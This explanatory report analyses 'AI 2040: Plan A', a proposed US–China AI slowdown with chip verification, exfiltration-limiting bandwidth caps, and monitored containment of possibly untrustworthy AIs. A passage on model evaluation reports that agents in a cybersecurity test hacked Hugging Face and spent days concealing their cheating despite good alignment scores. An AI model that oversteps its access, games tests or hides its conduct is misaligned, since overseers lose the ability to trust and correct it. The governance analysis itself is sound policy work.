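Amodei wants the law to require companies to host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has begun doing voluntarily. He also wants it to require risk assessments, testing and audits. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, he proposes speed limits. Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not currently require a slowdown, but a legal speed limit would require one from both the company that crossed it and its competitors.

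## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal for a US–China slowdown

A US law limiting the pace of AI development would not bind companies in China, so the United States could lose its lead by passing one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is meant to remove that worry. In the plan, the United States and China slow AI down together and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict that it will happen.

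### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

Plan A is an example of backcasting, or reasoning backwards from a goal. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, uses the term "theory of victory" for a desired end state and a path that could reach it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has mapped the strategic visions that people in AI governance hold.

Roughly, Plan A argues that people should build superintelligence only when they know how to align it, and that finding out will take years and probably the help of AI as capable as the best human experts. It reasons that neither the US nor China will wait that long if its rival might use the time to get ahead, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. That requires knowing where the other's chips are, so the plan begins by counting them.

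This explains why the steps are needed, but not why anyone would take them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it would in real life, which includes trying to cheat. Plan A therefore tries seriously to work out what China would do, but mostly doesn't examine whether Washington would make the choices it assumes.

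### From counting chips to superintelligence

Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Under Plan A, both governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments can trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed sites that the other country can inspect.

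In the scenario, large-scale training stops for about six months in 2029, while companies keep running their existing models. Governments could enforce this with simple hardware changes, because chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second, or 4,000 times less.

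Training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies may train models only in special research centres, where nearly everything except the model weights and some of the data is open to the public. Anyone can buy computing time there and study a half-trained model. A company gains little by racing to a discovery if its rivals get it immediately. For example, a company today might adopt a method that makes models more capable but their reasoning unreadable, because it fears that a competitor will do so first. Under Plan A, it could see whether any competitor was trying to adopt such a method.

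To stop anyone smuggling out a model, the centres limit outgoing data to about a megabyte a second. Astral Codex Ten estimates that copying the weights over the network would take decades. That is true of a model of about 1,000 terabytes, which would take three decades, but a 10-terabyte model would take only four months. Smaller models are protected mostly because the centres also publish everything they send out, which gives inspectors a chance to notice the copying.

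Under Plan A, each country also puts its new data centres where its rival can destroy them. America's go in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and the chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. If either country breaks the deal, both should expect to lose their compute, an arrangement the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

In the scenario, AI soon takes over most office jobs. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while the economy roughly doubles every year. Governments auction permits for new compute and robots, and the US uses the money to pay everyone a citizen's dividend. After adjusting for falling prices, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is an eightfold increase each year, much faster than the economy grows, so the dividend would have to take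 a rapidly growing share of the economy.

Growth this fast could upset the balance between the two countries. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Under Plan A, the US and China gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Most of the improvement comes from more compute, because the deal holds back new algorithms. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted people and set huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment. The systems may not be trustworthy yet, so safety depends on keeping them in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and people investigate anything suspicious.

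Around 2040 in the scenario, once researchers are very sure they have solved alignment, governments give AI final control over things like nuclear weapons and leave ordinary policy to people. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

| Step | What it depends on | Who must agree | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Accurate sales records and access for inspectors | Both governments and the chip makers | A large hidden project could overtake everyone |
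| Pause in training | Equipment that can detect or block training | Both governments and data centre owners | Each country has to assume the other is still training |
| Total Research Transparency | Secure storage for model weights | AI companies, which lose their trade secrets | Companies still have a reason to race |
| Exposed data centres | Fast detection and a credible threat | Both armed forces, Canada and Mongolia | A country that cheats keeps its compute |
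| Citizen's dividend | Very fast growth | Congress | Most people lose their income and may turn against the deal |
| Slow scaling | Safeguards that hold and good judgement about each increase | Both governments, every time | A misaligned AI may escape |
| Superintelligence | A reliable solution to alignment | Both governments | People lose control, or have to keep an ageing treaty alive |

### Slowing down or stopping

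Plan S would stop the development of more capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, has proposed a version of it. The AI Futures Project included Plan S as an alternative branch of its scenario, and a team member wrote in a discussion of the announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

The choice depends largely on how long a treaty can last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Astral Codex Ten's count. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume with alignment still unsolved, so Plan A is meant to solve alignment while the treaty holds.

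Suppose a treaty has the same chance of collapsing every year. Plan A needs it to last about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, while some supporters of a stop hope for more than 25 years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 11 years | Chance of lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 28% |
| 10% | 31% | 7% |

If a collapse would be equally bad under either plan, and the yearly risk of one is 5 per cent, the longer wait is worthwhile only if it makes success about twice as likely once the wait is over. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the wait has to make success only about 15 per cent more likely.

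However, Plan A's treaty may be more fragile than Plan S's, because both countries keep building compute and so have more to gain from cheating as the years pass. If this raised the yearly risk of breakdown from 5 to 11 per cent, Plan A's 11 years would be no safer than Plan S's 25 years at 5 per cent.

Supporters of a stop also have to explain how they would use the extra time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested using it to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about superintelligence. The reply was that raising the intelligence of the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, so the suggestion depends on whether the treaty can last that long.

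### Davidson's objection to building more compute

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks that it could make a later disaster much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* he compares the growing stock of compute to dry wood piling up in a city threatened by fire. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would therefore be faster by a factor of

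5² = 25 in 2033, or 5⁴ = 625 in 2040

An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could also start using all the published algorithms it had banned.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster would add little danger. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

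The AI Futures Project had considered this problem, which Davidson raised when he read a draft. The group prefers to improve AI with more hardware, partly because algorithms leak to hidden projects and compute does not. It roughly estimates that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under Total Research Transparency. Larger models can also do well while reasoning in readable English, which Davidson agrees is probably safer. The group accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both verification and compute destruction are reliable.

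Davidson mainly doubts that anyone would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works when both sides hold back because each expects the other to retaliate, but this threat works only if the cheated country actually attacks. If the US cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres to stop it. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

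China would also end up further behind the US. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the US by 2040, but after the destruction it would have only a tenth as much, counting the chips both countries keep in storage. A Chinese leader might well hesitate for a few days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over.

False alarms make the decision to attack harder. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a country cheats and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and that inspectors catch nine cheats out of ten. Slightly fewer than half of all alarms would then be real. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems order the attack without asking anyone. That would prevent hesitation, but with these invented numbers it would mean about a 10 per cent chance of destroying most of the economy by mistake over 11 years.

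His preferred alternative is to stop building compute and let algorithms improve slowly. He is not sure that this is safer, since algorithms leak, but it is easier to reverse. Governments can loosen hardware limits later, but they will be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres once they have built them, which is a strong reason to start with hardware limits. The AI Futures Project has encouraged others to work out a version of the plan that takes this approach, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

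### Verification, hidden projects and human judgement

The equipment needed to verify a slowdown does not yet exist at scale. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting it ready would take one to two years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which devices on the network cables record the data passing through. Inspectors would later rerun a random sample of the recorded computations on isolated machines to check that the data centre did what its owner declared.

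Inspectors can reduce costs by checking a random sample of a data centre's work. If 1 per cent of the work is forbidden training, 300 samples have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. If only 0.1 per cent is forbidden, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. Sampling works only if the devices record everything and the owner can't tamper with them. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of running a model on tasks.

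*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that there are workable ways to verify some international agreements, and that more research now would make these methods cheaper and less intrusive. According to the report, detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political difficulties, but Plan A depends mainly on large data centres, which are much easier to inspect.

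Hidden projects are harder to rule out. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The group thinks a secret project with 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

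By the group's own rule, a project with a tenth of the compute takes five times as long. If a company with a fifth of the world's compute could go through an intelligence explosion in a year, a secret project with 1.5 per cent, about 13 times less, would need roughly six years. This estimate depends heavily on the one-year assumption, but a secret project could plausibly finish before 2040. It would finish sooner if it began with a stolen model that was already good at AI research, which is a good reason to start the deal early.

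Each time the two governments consider raising the ceiling, they must decide whether the current models are safe enough, and the models may be hiding signs that they are not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that agents spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated on the test. Kokotajlo says these agents had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations.

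Total Research Transparency would help by letting thousands of outside researchers look for mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. The AI Futures Project accepts so many leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than hidden projects. But researchers can't make officials listen to them, and in one ending of AI 2027 the committee votes to continue despite worrying evidence.

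### Political will in Washington

In his spoken statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo made two immediate recommendations, both domestic (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*; Kokotajlo, 2026). He asked for much more transparency, noting that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to move compute away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were using about half of theirs for it, and he suggested 10 per cent as an example. He proposed judging companies that say they are slowing down by whether their progress towards automating research actually slows.

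The senators disagreed about China. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", and that Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run wild. Plan A is designed to meet Ernst's concern by not requiring either country to trust the other. Gallego's point supports the assumption that China might accept. China would also gain from the deal because it is behind. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China catch up and then win if the deal collapsed.

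Neither government appears to have responded officially to Plan A, but related ideas are being discussed in Washington. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is closer to Plan S than to Plan A. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss a slowdown at their September dialogue on AI. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

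A warning system would be useful, but it would be a far smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly.

### Less time for the first steps

Plan A's deal begins in 2029, about a year before AI can take over all the coding at a leading company. Kokotajlo's August forecast put that milestone in November 2027, which would move the start of the deal to November 2026. The group's forecasts moved earlier still that month. If the latest forecasts are right, the planned starting point has already passed, and verification equipment that takes one to two years to prepare may arrive too late.

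Lifland and colleagues add that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. A secret project could then begin much closer to an intelligence explosion than Plan A assumes.

Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but the group had already started to reconsider that order. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that starting with domestic regulation might be better. A domestic slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because its companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal.

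In November the group proposed that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S. If the explosion were otherwise expected in late 2027, the delay would move it to late 2028. Verification equipment could be ready by then if work began immediately, but there would be no time for slow negotiations.

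By December the recommendation had become more urgent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. It would turn to Plan B only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. Under Plan B, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

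Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how far the US can get alone, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this lead is better measured in hardware, since the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A temporary pause therefore seems an acceptable risk, because the US could use its extra compute to speed up again if talks failed. A pause of many years seems riskier, because China could build or buy more chips in that time.
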